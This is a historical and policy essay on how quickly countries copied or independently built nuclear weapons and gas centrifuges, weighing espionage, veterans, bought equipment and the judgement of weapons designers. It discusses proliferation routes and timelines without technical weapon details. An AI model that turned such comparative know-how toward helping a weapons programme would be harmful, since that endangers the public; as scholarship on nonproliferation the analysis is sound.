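Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, was already working on his own design when he saw Fuchs's material. He and Kurchatov decided to copy the American bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly and copying seemed safer. When Khariton asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat the calculations and experiments.

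Engineering seems to have caused the Soviet programme the most trouble. Chemical engineers had to learn to make large explosive castings of even quality, and others had to develop the electrical system that set them off. The physicists had little experience of production. In 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, as Khariton's deputy, and another senior engineer took over the electrical work. Dennis, like MacKenzie and Spinardi, concludes that the Soviets had to reinvent the Americans' tacit knowledge.

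This is probably true of some of the work, but the Soviets also repeated so much of it for a simpler reason. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, feared that the Americans had planted false information. He set up parallel laboratories to check it, and kept a group of German scientists working separately in case the Soviet team failed. Only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could see the stolen papers, and they had to sign a promise not to spread the contents. Other scientists, who couldn't see the papers, thought that Kurchatov had remarkable intuition, and they had to work out the results again, even those that could have been written down in a few lines.

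Khariton's remark also calls for some caution, because he had led the design work and had an obvious reason to stress how much of it his team had done. He made the remark after the Soviet public had begun to learn how much the project owed to spies. Many scientists had believed the bomb was entirely their own work, and Holloway describes the subject as awkward for them.

A larger problem is that the Soviets could not build the bomb until they had enough plutonium. Kurchatov's first schedule called for a bomb in 1947. But in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium, and General Groves had secretly gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known supply. Khariton helped to find a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That reactor started in December 1946.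 The first reactor for producing plutonium started in June 1948, according to a review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, and the Soviets then lost more time to faults and a long shutdown. They had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway thinks that with an earlier supply, they would have made their first bomb a simpler, gun-type uranium weapon.

By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, about half of them finding or mining uranium. The Soviets could not have tested a plutonium bomb much before 1949, however good their drawings were. So four years is an upper limit on how long it took them to copy the weapon itself, and the true figure may be much lower.

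### How much time did spying save?

In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway wrote that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that the intelligence saved two or three years. The Carnegie Corporation (1995) reported his view more loosely, as "months or even years". Kurchatov told a party official that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research".

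Gordin is more doubtful that spying saved the Soviets time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* he argued that they spent so much effort checking the stolen material that it may not have saved them any, though it surely spared them a lot of uncertainty. He gives more weight than most historians to the Smyth Report, which the Soviets translated and distributed widely. It gave them a list of the plants they would need and a basic manual for the workforce, while only a few people saw the spies' papers. He told a Carnegie Council audience that the Soviets would probably have had a bomb "in not much longer" without spies. But he wrote in the 2011 symposium that he resists arguing about what would have happened otherwise, so his remark seems to be an informed guess.

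Others think nobody can quantify it. Barton Bernstein, another contributor to the symposium, noted that large parts of the Soviet record were still secret. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, gave the more basic reason that the Soviets redid all the work independently. He added that they had some stolen information on making fissile material but had to work out most of it themselves.

The spies probably saved the Soviets some time, because checking an answer is usually quicker than finding it. The warning about the plutonium gun gives a rough idea of how much. Without it, the Soviets might have kept working on a gun until they could measure plutonium from their own reactor, sometime after December 1946. They would then have had about two years to develop implosion before they had enough plutonium for a bomb. Los Alamos took only a year from giving up the plutonium gun to testing an implosion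 bomb, but it had already started on implosion and had more resources. On these assumptions, the warning could have saved from a few months to a couple of years, which is compatible with the lower part of Holloway's range and with Gordin's remark.

Whatever the exact figure, the saving came from explicit knowledge. The Soviets learned which approach would fail, which one had worked and roughly what the result looked like. Fuchs could write all of this down, and people who had never met him could use it.

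American forecasts from the time also suggest how large a barrier know-how was. Wellerstein explains that generals like Groves expected a new country to be delayed by having to reinvent industrial know-how and "tricks of the trade." In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy, and probably 20. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who thought such secrets mattered less, guessed in 1946 that another country could build one in about five.

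Groves based his forecast on know-how and on his control of uranium, which he could not mention in public. According to Gordin, the shortages Groves foresaw did slow the Soviets more than anything else. Groves had not allowed for how much Stalin would sacrifice for the bomb. Even so, he believed in industrial know-how more than almost anyone, and he overestimated the Soviet delay by a factor of four or five.

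### Britain had the people as well

Britain had people with direct experience of Los Alamos, which the Soviet team lacked. More than twenty members of the British wartime mission had worked there, in many of the laboratory's divisions. They included Geoffrey Taylor, whose conversations had helped the Americans to understand implosion, and Fuchs. Dennis observes that Britain therefore had Fuchs himself, while the Soviet Union had only his documents.

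An American law ended the collaboration in 1946, and the mission had left its written records in New Mexico. When the British started their own project in 1947, they also decided to copy the Nagasaki bomb. Former members of the mission helped to compile "a working manual" from memory, which they hoped would spare Britain "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was particularly helpful because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of what the laboratory had done and, unlike his colleagues, he had kept some papers.

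The manual is the closest this history comes to testing whether people can save a skill by writing it down before they lose access to it. The veterans could list the parts of the bomb clearly and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about how to make the parts. They remembered some convenient tricks for handling plutonium, but their knowledge of its metallurgy was "sketchy", and none of them knew how to make the crucibles for casting it. The British felt confident about the explosive charges, yet they could not stop the castings from shrinking unevenly. Engineers often had to invent ways of building the firing circuits, and the women on the production line then had to practise these methods until they got them right.

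This case was not a fair test of what a laboratory could record if it planned ahead, because about twenty visitors, who had not seen every part of the work, were trying to reconstruct it without their notes. A full staff with several years and its own files would presumably do better. Still, the gaps in their reconstruction were mostly in manufacturing rather than design.

The planners had expected much less work. In November 1944 they envisaged a postwar research establishment with fewer than 400 staff to develop both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the atomic programme had more than 5,000 staff, excluding industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone. The 1944 and 1952 figures do not cover quite the same thing, but the underestimate resembles Oppenheimer's in 1942. The last year was a rush, and the team solved some serious problems only just before the test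 in October 1952.

Britain therefore had the most personal contact with an earlier programme, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. This seems to count against the view that contact with experienced people is what makes copying quick, but the two programmes had very unequal resources. Other British government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend on fissile material, whereas Stalin had told Kurchatov to spare no expense. The veterans may have saved Britain several years, but there was no similar country without veterans to compare it with.

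The British bomb also differed from the American one more than the Soviet copy did. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon. They wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight, then worried that a chain reaction might start during the work. In September 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, changed the design of the bomb's centre, and his team changed it again in 1951.

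MacKenzie and Spinardi cite this as one sign that copying is difficult. They are right that the British did not set out to be original, since they wanted "the safe feeling" of making something already known to work. But a team that had inherited every skill at Los Alamos might have made both changes, because the first came from a different safety requirement and the second gave stronger compression in exchange for a more complicated structure.

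### Livermore's failed tests

Livermore could use the American stock of fissile material, so its case lacks the biggest complication of the foreign ones. The laboratory opened in September 1952 after Edward Teller campaigned for a rival to Los Alamos. Its core was about forty people from Berkeley, half of them physicists with recent doctorates. Few of the staff had designed a nuclear weapon.

Livermore staff with the right clearances could read everything that Los Alamos had written down, including diagrams and test data. Los Alamos also provided some technical assistance, but the two laboratories did not always find it easy to work together face to face, because Los Alamos staff resented Teller's criticism and felt they had not received enough credit for the first thermonuclear explosion.

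Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, both fizzled. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower under the device standing. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, gave less than a tenth of the expected yield. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

Dennis uses the 1953 failures to argue that capable people with full access to secret information can still find it hard to make a weapon. But Livermore was trying an unconventional core material in the hope of producing smaller bombs, not copying a weapon Los Alamos had already made, and skill at copying would not have helped its designers predict how that material would behave. Experienced laboratories also had fizzles when they tried new designs. If Los Alamos veterans had looked at the plans and predicted the failures, that would be good evidence that they had judgement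 that was not captured in their files. Without such a prediction, the tests mainly show that new designs are risky.

Livermore exploded its first device less than seven months after it opened, though some of its people had been working together since 1950. It had fissile material, a test site and many suitable suppliers in the country. The device did not work properly, but a new team had designed it, had it built and measured the result in a small fraction of the time that any foreign programme took. This suggests that much of the delay elsewhere came from building an industry, and less of it from developing the weapon itself.

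### The reported gift to Pakistan

Pakistan ought to be a better test than any of these, on the available reports. Dennis, who warns that he is relying on news stories, says that China supplied bomb blueprints and some highly enriched uranium in 1982. American officials described the design as a missile warhead that China had successfully tested in 1966. If this is right, Pakistan had a proven design and the material for a first weapon, and could have tried to copy the bomb without waiting for its own plants.

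Dennis concludes that the gift of a bomb design barely sped up Pakistan's programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the device. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a similar assessment, that mastering implosion took several years even with a design known to work. One American official reportedly compared the design to a cookbook recipe, which does not guarantee a good cake on the first try.

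This would be strong evidence for tacit knowledge if the details were reliable, but most of them come from unnamed officials and the press. It is not publicly known whether Chinese engineers came with the drawings, how complete the drawings were, or when Pakistan first had a working weapon. The date of its first test doesn't show when it had one, because Pakistan tested in May 1998, a few weeks after India did, and its government could have had a usable bomb for years before choosing to explode one.

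### Why first tests usually succeeded

If newcomers lack an important skill, their first bombs would probably fail. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the first foreign tests all seem to have worked, and they admit that this appears to count against a strong version of their view. The best-known exception since then is North Korea's first test, in 2006, which was much weaker than expected. Dennis expected more early failures, but in the test record before 1995, that expectation fits Livermore much better than it fits any foreign country.

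One explanation is that governments waited to test until they were almost sure the bomb would work. The Soviet Union had only one bomb in August 1949, and the test used it up. Its scientists believed they could lose their freedom or their lives if it failed. Holloway recounts a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in advance, though Holloway doubts the list existed. People in that position naturally choose a proven design and check everything. Livermore could take more risks because it had more material and the United States already had working bombs from Los Alamos.

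A lack of skill would then have shown up as long preparation instead of failed tests. But the wait for fissile material makes it hard to tell how long the preparation took, so the good record of first tests does not refute MacKenzie and Spinardi. It does limit what they can claim about the need for tests, because the Soviet, British, French, Chinese and Indian teams all acquired enough skill to make a first bomb work before carrying out any nuclear test of their own.

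### The hydrogen bomb exception

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to start fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join together, and it can be many times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Four other countries followed the United States in moving from atomic bombs to hydrogen bombs, and three of them did it faster than the United States had.

| Country | First atomic test | First thermonuclear test | Years between |
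| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |

The Soviet date is debatable because the device tested in August 1953 worked differently from the American one. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with features similar to the American design in November 1955. Using that later date makes the Soviet gap six years, which is still shorter than the American gap.

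MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as a sign that tacit knowledge matters more for the first step, from nothing to an atomic bomb, than for the second. The designers they interviewed were also more confident that they could calculate the fusion stage from known physics. But the Americans were also slow because they spent years on a design that looked increasingly doubtful, until Stanislaw Ulam and Teller proposed a better one in early 1951. The first full-scale test came the following year. The delay was largely due to a missing idea, and later countries at least knew that some design would work.

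Spies probably did not give the Soviets that idea. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) recounts that Fuchs attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos less than four years before his confession in January 1950. He reported on it to Moscow, but according to The New York Review of Books, the ideas discussed there turned out to be misleading. Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. An early Soviet design failed when Igor Tamm's group checked the calculations. Andrei Sakharov, a member of the group, then came up with the approach that led to the 1953 test.

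The Soviet Union took about four years to build an atomic bomb with a detailed description of one, and about four more to build its first thermonuclear device without a useful description. Having a good description does not seem to have determined how long either project took. By 1949 the Soviets had a team that had built a bomb, as well as the reactors, factories and test site. MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect the team's experience to make the next weapon easier to build, but the factories would have made it easier too, and we cannot separate the two effects from the dates alone.

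## Programmes that relied on public knowledge and bought equipment

In the 1930s Merle Tuve brought in a Berkeley graduate before he would build a cyclotron. Dennis points out that a factory today can buy a particle accelerator, and its staff only have to learn how to run it. If equipment has replaced the skills behind the bomb in the same way, judging by the programmes of the 1940s and 1950s would exaggerate how much a newcomer must learn from other people. Later programmes had access to far more published information and could buy far more equipment. Some succeeded with a handful of engineers, while Libya's programme ran for many years and achieved almost nothing.

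### France and China

France tested its first bomb in February 1960 and China in October 1964. Neither had a Los Alamos veteran on its weapons team or, as far as outsiders know, a complete design to copy. Several French scientists had worked on reactors and plutonium chemistry in Canada during the war, and Soviet specialists helped China with its nuclear plants until 1960, though Moscow broke a promise to give China a sample bomb. The foreign help seems to have mostly concerned producing fissile material, so both countries had to work out much of the weapon themselves.

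Both first tests worked. China's success is more striking because the country was very poor and its foreign advisers left four years before the test. A determined state could therefore acquire weapon-specific skills without an experienced designer to teach it, which limits how much protection the loss of those skills could offer.

### Iraq bought experience

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq relied on both published knowledge and foreign suppliers. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, writes in his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that the attack seems to have strengthened Iraq's ambitions and pushed it towards making its own gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning cylinders separate the lighter, fissile form of uranium from the heavier one.

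Iraq also built calutrons, the electromagnetic machines that Ernest Lawrence had developed to enrich uranium for the Manhattan Project. Foreign intelligence agencies had apparently expected the Iraqis to start where other countries had left off, not to repeat work from the 1940s. Dennis thinks the agencies did not understand how skilled the Iraqis were. He also thinks Iraq might eventually have made a bomb with calutrons but could never have made many.

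Specifications in a report published in 1960 helped the Iraqis with their centrifuges, according to Carrigan (2007) in *Learning to build the bomb*. The Iraqis had little practical experience, so they relied on German engineers who had worked on centrifuges for years. Kemp counts Iraq and South Africa as the only two countries whose foreign help was good enough and early enough to give them a useful centrifuge capability sooner.

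Estimates published after the war put Iraq anywhere from about a year to several years away from a bomb. Nobody can check them, because the war and the inspections that followed stopped the work. In his chapter, Kemp writes that the German engineers sped the Iraqis up, but in MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview from the same year, he names Iraq as a country that its own political and bureaucratic institutions may have held back. Both could be true, because consultants can help a team solve an engineering problem without improving the way the government runs the programme.

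### Libya bought equipment

Libya is the clearest case of a country that tried to make up for a lack of skill by buying equipment. Its main supplier was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor and stolen designs for Pakistan in 1975. He later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

Khan apparently promised the Libyans a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, including the means to machine the fissile material. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qadhafi, had already bought advanced Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. Even a complete weapons plant would have left Libya dependent on its supplier for the skills needed to assemble a bomb.

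Khan said much the same about his customers. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, quotes him in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) as saying that the Iranians and Libyans lacked infrastructure, trained staff and "technical know-how". Montgomery adds that they bought incomplete plans and used or broken parts for a weak centrifuge. Kemp writes that Libya's programme failed both before and after Khan's help, largely because the country could not organise stable development work. In 2003 American and British intelligence, which had thoroughly infiltrated Khan's network, arranged for a ship carrying parts to Libya to be intercepted. Libya gave up its programme in return for better relations and relief from sanctions.

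Libya may not have been trying very hard. Montgomery mentions that Qadhafi may have wanted the programme at least partly as something to bargain away. If so, the programme's failure is weaker evidence about skill than it seems.

Libya's experience suggests a limit to the black-box argument. A laboratory that buys a machine for copying DNA already employs people who can prepare the samples and notice when the results look wrong. The machine replaces one rare skill but still requires many common ones. Libya was short of those too, so a black box was much less useful to it.

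3-D printing could be the next black box, because a digital file can in principle replace much of a machinist's work. Montgomery argues that the technology still requires a lot of tacit knowledge and good machinery, and he found no evidence that it has made nuclear proliferation more likely. He expects it to benefit countries that already have advanced weapons programmes more than newcomers.

### The drawings that slowed Pakistan down

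Pakistan had engineers and eventually built its centrifuges, but the plans Khan stole may have delayed the work. The country had been planning a simple machine of its own. Khan's drawings showed an advanced one, which the European enrichment company Urenco had abandoned before he stole the plans. The drawings left out manufacturing details that would have hinted at how hard the machine was to make, and nobody was there to explain the designers' choices.

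The Pakistanis switched to the advanced machine and had to change all their other enrichment plans to suit it. Kemp puts the development time at six years, compared with an average of about two for countries that developed simple centrifuges by themselves. After many compromises, the Pakistani version performed worse than the simple machines usually did. Iran and Libya then bought the same troublesome design.

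Montgomery concludes that the spread of Khan's technology slowed proliferation. He chose the network because a transfer of technology should have been especially likely to work there. His conclusion depends on what the recipient countries would have done otherwise, and he and Kemp both assume that Pakistan would have kept to its simpler plan and made it work. Missing tacit knowledge also may not have caused the delay, since an advanced centrifuge is harder for anyone to build. But somebody from Urenco could have told the Pakistanis in a few minutes that the company had given up on the design, which makes this relational knowledge in Collins's terms.

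### Kemp's study of twenty countries

Most countries with centrifuges developed them without Khan's help. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp used their history to argue that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. His argument is the strongest quantitative challenge to the view that tacit knowledge keeps the bomb out of reach.

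Kemp thought policymakers had drawn the wrong lessons by looking only at the most recent cases of proliferation, many of which involved smuggling. He therefore included every centrifuge programme he could find, military or civilian. His twenty countries include Australia, Italy, Japan and Sweden as well as Pakistan, Iran and Libya. He studied what the technology required and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He also drew on formerly secret American and British government studies.

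He measured how long programmes without foreign assistance took to develop a basic centrifuge that a factory could mass-produce. Among programmes whose dates he knew, the average was 25 months, with a spread of 11 months either way. Summaries of the study differ slightly on how many countries managed this alone. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, gives thirteen out of twenty in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, and adds that several others could have done so. Nextgov's *Expert*, a news report on the same study, gives fourteen countries and a total of 21 programmes.

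The teams were often tiny. The early American and British engineers had modest educations and essentially no relevant experience, and they used basic metalworking equipment like that now found in a college workshop. When the British built their first pilot plant, they hired unskilled workers, whom Kemp's chapter calls "milkmen", to make the parts on an assembly line. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the practical work had needed most of the skilled staff.

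| Programme | What it had to go on | Technical staff | Development time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, from 1960 | An engineer from the Soviet programme had rebuilt the machine there | No more than 15 | About 15 months |
| Britain, from 1960 | Technology transferred by the US government | No more than 15 | About 15 months |
| Australia, from 1965 | Probably published reports | 3 to 6 | Almost 6 years |
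| Pakistan, with Khan's design | Stolen plans for an advanced machine | Unknown | 6 years |

### How the centrifuge design became public

The early history of the centrifuge looks a lot like that of Collins's lasers. German and Austrian scientists captured by the Soviet army worked with Soviet colleagues to turn an unsuccessful American design into a very good machine, which they perfected in 1953. When the prisoners went home in 1956, they took the basic principles in their heads. American intelligence officers interviewed one of them, West Germany hired two, and Dutch designers learned the main ideas from another in a long conversation at a conference. In 1958 the US government commissioned one of the former prisoners, Gernot Zippe, to build the Soviet machine again in America.

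Between 1958 and 1960 the US government released the reports that Zippe wrote under his contract. They were the first written description of the machine outside the Soviet Union. American officials soon tried to make centrifuge research secret throughout the West, but they were too late. Several countries started programmes over the next two decades, and according to Kemp's chapter almost all of them worked from the published reports.

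This is an unusually good record of tacit knowledge becoming explicit. At first the design existed only in people's heads and spread through personal contact. After one of those people wrote it down carefully, it spread through libraries. The record suggests that much of what the prisoners knew was relational, because they could put it into words that strangers could use.

### What the numbers show

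The development history of this machine counts against the prediction that documents do not make copying quick. The original work took up to eight years after the war, while later teams took about two years on average.

The study's result looks stronger than it is because the fastest teams had more than documents to work from. Zippe had rebuilt the Soviet centrifuge in the United States just before the American programme began, and the US government passed the technology on to Britain. Israeli students learned centrifuge physics from American experts. Kemp treats these programmes as independent because no foreigner built their machines for them, but a sociologist looking for tacit knowledge would count such contacts as a possible way of passing it on.

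Australia is probably a better test of what people can do from documents. Its programme was the slowest independent one on record, but also the smallest. Three to six people worked for six years, or about 18 to 35 person-years, compared with at most 19 for the British team. The Australian figure also includes the work needed to get a group of linked centrifuges running, a later stage than a design ready for production. These rough figures suggest that the Australians may not have needed much more labour than the British, so their small staff could explain most of the delay. Personal contact may have saved the British some work, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary for success.

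The average also leaves out failures. Libya never produced a good centrifuge, so it has no development time to include, and a country that quietly gave up after a year may be missing from the record. The 25-month average therefore applies only to programmes that succeed. On the other hand, most of the programmes date from the 1960s and 1970s. Kemp expects the work to be easier for a team starting today, which would have better machine tools, many more publications and desktop computers.

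*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference presentation, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea turned to foreign suppliers because they could not make centrifuges by themselves. Kemp, however, argues that Pakistan, Iraq and Iran had all started before they received help, and that the purchases often did them little good. Neither argument quite settles whether these countries could have succeeded alone, since a country may buy equipment it could have made, or start a programme it could not have completed without help. Montgomery suggests that these governments wanted a shortcut and lacked confidence in their own industry, which would explain the purchases whether or not that lack of confidence was justified.

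Kemp concludes that technology controls can no longer stop states from making simple centrifuges, and that governments should do more to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of a stronger enemy or a desire for status. He does not want to abolish the controls, and according to Nextgov he thinks they still hold back high-performance centrifuges and other routes to the bomb. Jenkins adds that the controls force a country to develop the technology at home and spend time finding out what has gone wrong.

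### From enriching uranium to designing a weapon

Kemp's result matters for the bomb as a whole because producing fissile material is the most difficult step, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). If that step has become much easier, a new programme should be quicker overall, even if designing the weapon takes as much tacit knowledge as before.

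It is less clear whether the design work has become easier in the same way. Engineers in a centrifuge programme can build a prototype, break it, and soon try again. Iran's engineers had all the materials they needed, but many of their centrifuges destroyed themselves, and at first nobody knew why. The cause was a small detail in how technicians handled the parts during assembly. Carrigan cites this episode as evidence that tacit knowledge is important, and estimates that the Iranians lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. But an experienced engineer could have explained the problem in a sentence, and the Iranians solved it without that help. The episode is better evidence that trial and error can replace a teacher when each failure loses little time and equipment.

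Engineers can also do much of the work on a weapon by trial and error. They can test explosives, electronics and metal parts repeatedly, as Los Alamos did, and modern instruments and machine tools should help them at least as much as they help centrifuge builders. Kemp's finding probably applies fairly well to this part of the job. It applies less well to judging whether the complete device will work, because a team cannot test a dozen bombs and learn from each failure. Wellerstein's objection to the Nth Country design was about how confident a team could be that the complete device would work.

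In a passage that Nextgov quotes, Kemp also makes the broader claim that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static" while the abilities of states have grown. This is plausible for a first-generation bomb, and the Nth Country Experiment and the high success rate of first tests support it. But his twenty histories are about centrifuges, and most of the countries in them never tried to finish a weapon.

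Centrifuge work also has a civilian industry to sustain it, which weapons design does not. Power stations need enriched uranium, so companies would go on building and running centrifuges in a world without nuclear weapons, and their staff would keep the skills. Kemp has therefore shown that one essential skill is widespread and likely to outlast disarmament, but MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim was mainly about skills that would not survive it.

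### Where the scientists came from

Governments worried after 1991 that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries that wanted a bomb. The United States paid for programmes to give these scientists civilian work. Carrigan argues that officials were watching the wrong people. Countries that built nuclear weapons, or made serious progress towards them, almost always relied on their own scientists and almost never recruited foreigners for a significant part of the work. But they often sent their first generation of scientists abroad to train, usually in laboratories that worked on peaceful nuclear power, and then brought them home.

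The pattern appears in Britain, France and China in the 1950s, and later in Pakistan, India, Iraq and Iran. It also appears in South Africa, which sent future laboratory heads to the United States. The feared exodus never happened, although Libya, North Korea and Pakistan all had weapons programmes at the time. Meanwhile, Russia trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

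This fits the idea that people learn a craft by working beside those who already know it. But the trainees mostly learned general nuclear science and reactor engineering, which any country with a nuclear power programme can teach. The pattern is much weaker evidence about skills that only weapons laboratories have. Ambitious scientists from poorer countries often study abroad anyway, so the pattern might look similar even if the training had contributed little.

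The rule about foreigners also has more exceptions than Carrigan's article suggests. Captured scientists in the Soviet Union helped create the modern centrifuge, and German engineers in Iraq did work that Kemp considers important. Dennis adds that, judging from a 2011 IAEA report, Iran seems to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators. Carrigan discusses South Africa in some detail and names seven other countries, but gives no total number of cases and no method for choosing them, so it is hard to say how rare such exceptions are. These few exceptions were apparently useful, as one would expect if a little hands-on experience can save a capable team a lot of time.

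### Management, motives and missing skills

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that few of the many countries that could build nuclear weapons have them, partly because many governments manage their scientists badly. Rulers who govern through personal loyalty instead of strong institutions can waste good engineers by interfering with their work. Citing Hymans and others, Montgomery reports that such regimes, except military ones, seem to seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often.

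Montgomery himself allows for several causes of failure. He divides the spread of a technology into stages: a country gets access to it, puts it to use, and then has to fit it into the rest of its programme, while other countries try to stop it. Tacit knowledge matters mainly at the second stage, along with the complexity of the technology and the state of local industry. Poor management and weak motives cause problems at the third. On this view, a country can have the right drawings and still fail for unrelated reasons. He cites a count of at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and says that few achieved much.

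Sweden, Italy and Australia had the skill to develop centrifuges but never built a bomb, and the best explanation is motive. Missing knowledge better explains the delays in Pakistan and Iran, where competent engineers lost time on a bad design and on problems that a veteran would have recognised. They recovered, after losing weeks in one known case and perhaps a few years in another.

Libya fits Hymans's explanation, because complete plans and new parts would probably not have saved a programme that nobody could keep running. Iraq lies in between. It had capable people and good foreign help but possibly poor institutions, and then it ran out of time. Kemp also accepts that management is the remaining difficulty. He told MIT News that a state must still know how to run a research and development programme.

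Knowing how to run such a programme is arguably itself tacit knowledge, and Libya could not buy it from Khan. Collins would probably call it collective, since people learn it by working in organisations that already do it well. But it is not specific to weapons, so a country that can develop aircraft or power stations already has most of it, and would still have it after a long halt in weapons work.

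North Korea does not fit the management explanation well, because few states depend more on one ruler, yet its programme succeeded. It ordered some materials abroad, but it chose a better Pakistani centrifuge design than the one Libya and Iran had started with. Montgomery estimates that it was making the centrifuge parts at home by about 2009. Khan's centrifuges did not speed up its first test, in 2006, because that bomb used plutonium. A ruler who wants the bomb badly enough can apparently get good work out of engineers in a poor and isolated country, as Stalin did on a much larger scale.

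## Weapon designers' judgement before and after nuclear testing stopped

Histories of national programmes mostly record what newcomers managed to do. To find out what experienced designers had that newcomers lacked, MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty people between April 1989 and December 1991, most of them current or retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers said they relied on experienced judgement about what would work and which computer results to trust, and that they had learned much of it from nuclear tests. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. American designers have since maintained weapons without being able to explode them in tests, so their laboratories provide partial evidence on the uninvention argument.

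The interviews covered only unclassified matters. MacKenzie and Spinardi had no security clearance and did not seek one. They did not ask about the features of particular weapons, but they could ask in some detail how designers worked. Besides designers, they interviewed computing specialists who supported the simulations, two retired staff of the British weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, and well-known figures such as Edward Teller. They interviewed some people in groups, including seven at once at Livermore. In a group, colleagues can jog each other's memories, but they may also be reluctant to disagree in front of a stranger.

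### Why the codes needed tests

By the late 1980s, designers did most of their calculating with codes, the laboratories' word for computer programs that simulate nuclear explosions. A modern American code ran to between 100,000 and a million lines, and designers had many to choose from. Explicit knowledge seemed most likely to replace experience here, because the physics in the codes was mostly well established and nobody in the laboratories disputed it.

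The designers said the hard part was applying this physics to a particular object. One told the sociologists that nobody could write down all the relevant equations, "much less solve them", and that even the best codes left out major pieces of physics. Another thought the codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50. These percentages can only be impressions, since phenomena cannot be counted, but other interviewees agreed that every code was an approximation. The designers found boosting, which uses a little fusion to strengthen a fission explosion, especially hard to predict. The fusion starts only once the fission explosion is under way, so laboratory experiments could not reproduce it.

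Designers therefore corrected the codes with test results. They predicted what a device would do, exploded it, compared the measurements with the prediction, and adjusted the code to fit. Some numbers in the codes came from tests because nobody could derive them from theory. Designers did not use a new code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Predictions rarely matched the measurements exactly, and designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield (the energy released) was within 25 per cent of it.

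This standard can support either side. A bomb that explodes with 80 per cent of its expected force is still very effective, so the codes evidently contained most of what mattered. But designers had adjusted those codes to fit many earlier explosions, so their accuracy came partly from testing. Designers also remembered yields that fell well short for reasons they never found. At other times the code gave the right answer and they did not know why.

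Tests also gave designers limited information. Designers most wanted measurements from inside the device, but instruments there would have stopped it from working, and the explosion quickly destroyed any sensors nearby. Most of the data were totals over a period of time, so several different models could fit the same result, and a model that fitted one test might be badly wrong in other circumstances. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were experiments to improve designers' understanding of the physics rather than direct tests of a weapon design.

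### Five to ten years to train a designer

Designers used judgement to fill the gaps between theory, codes and tests. They had to decide which approximations were safe, and how temperature, age or small manufacturing irregularities would affect a weapon's performance. Much of this work was routine. Parts inevitably picked up nicks and scratches in the factories. Most of these did no harm, and discarding or fully testing every marked part would have cost far too much, so the factories asked designers at the laboratories to decide which defects mattered. In the late 1980s the Livermore designers handled about 150 to 200 such requests per month for each type of weapon.

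Interviewees said that a new designer with a suitable background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the number at about forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos, and said that no one else understood nuclear explosions. The estimates probably differ because the interviewees judged differently who counted as good.

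One designer tried to save this knowledge by writing a classified textbook of weapons design, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". MacKenzie and Spinardi treat this as evidence that some of the knowledge could not be put into words. It is some evidence for that, but he may have meant that the field changed faster than he could write. If so, a halt in design work would make the textbook easier to finish.

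Young designers learned by working beside older ones, who checked their simulations and their interpretation of experiments. Colleagues also scrutinised every design before it went into production. Designers competed for places on the schedule of nuclear tests. One told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty got a place, and that he had seen men in tears over how colleagues received their ideas. The judgement that interviewees described was therefore partly collective. Colleagues gave more weight to a designer's opinion if he had been right before, and they could all see from the test results whether he was right.

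### The interest in keeping tests

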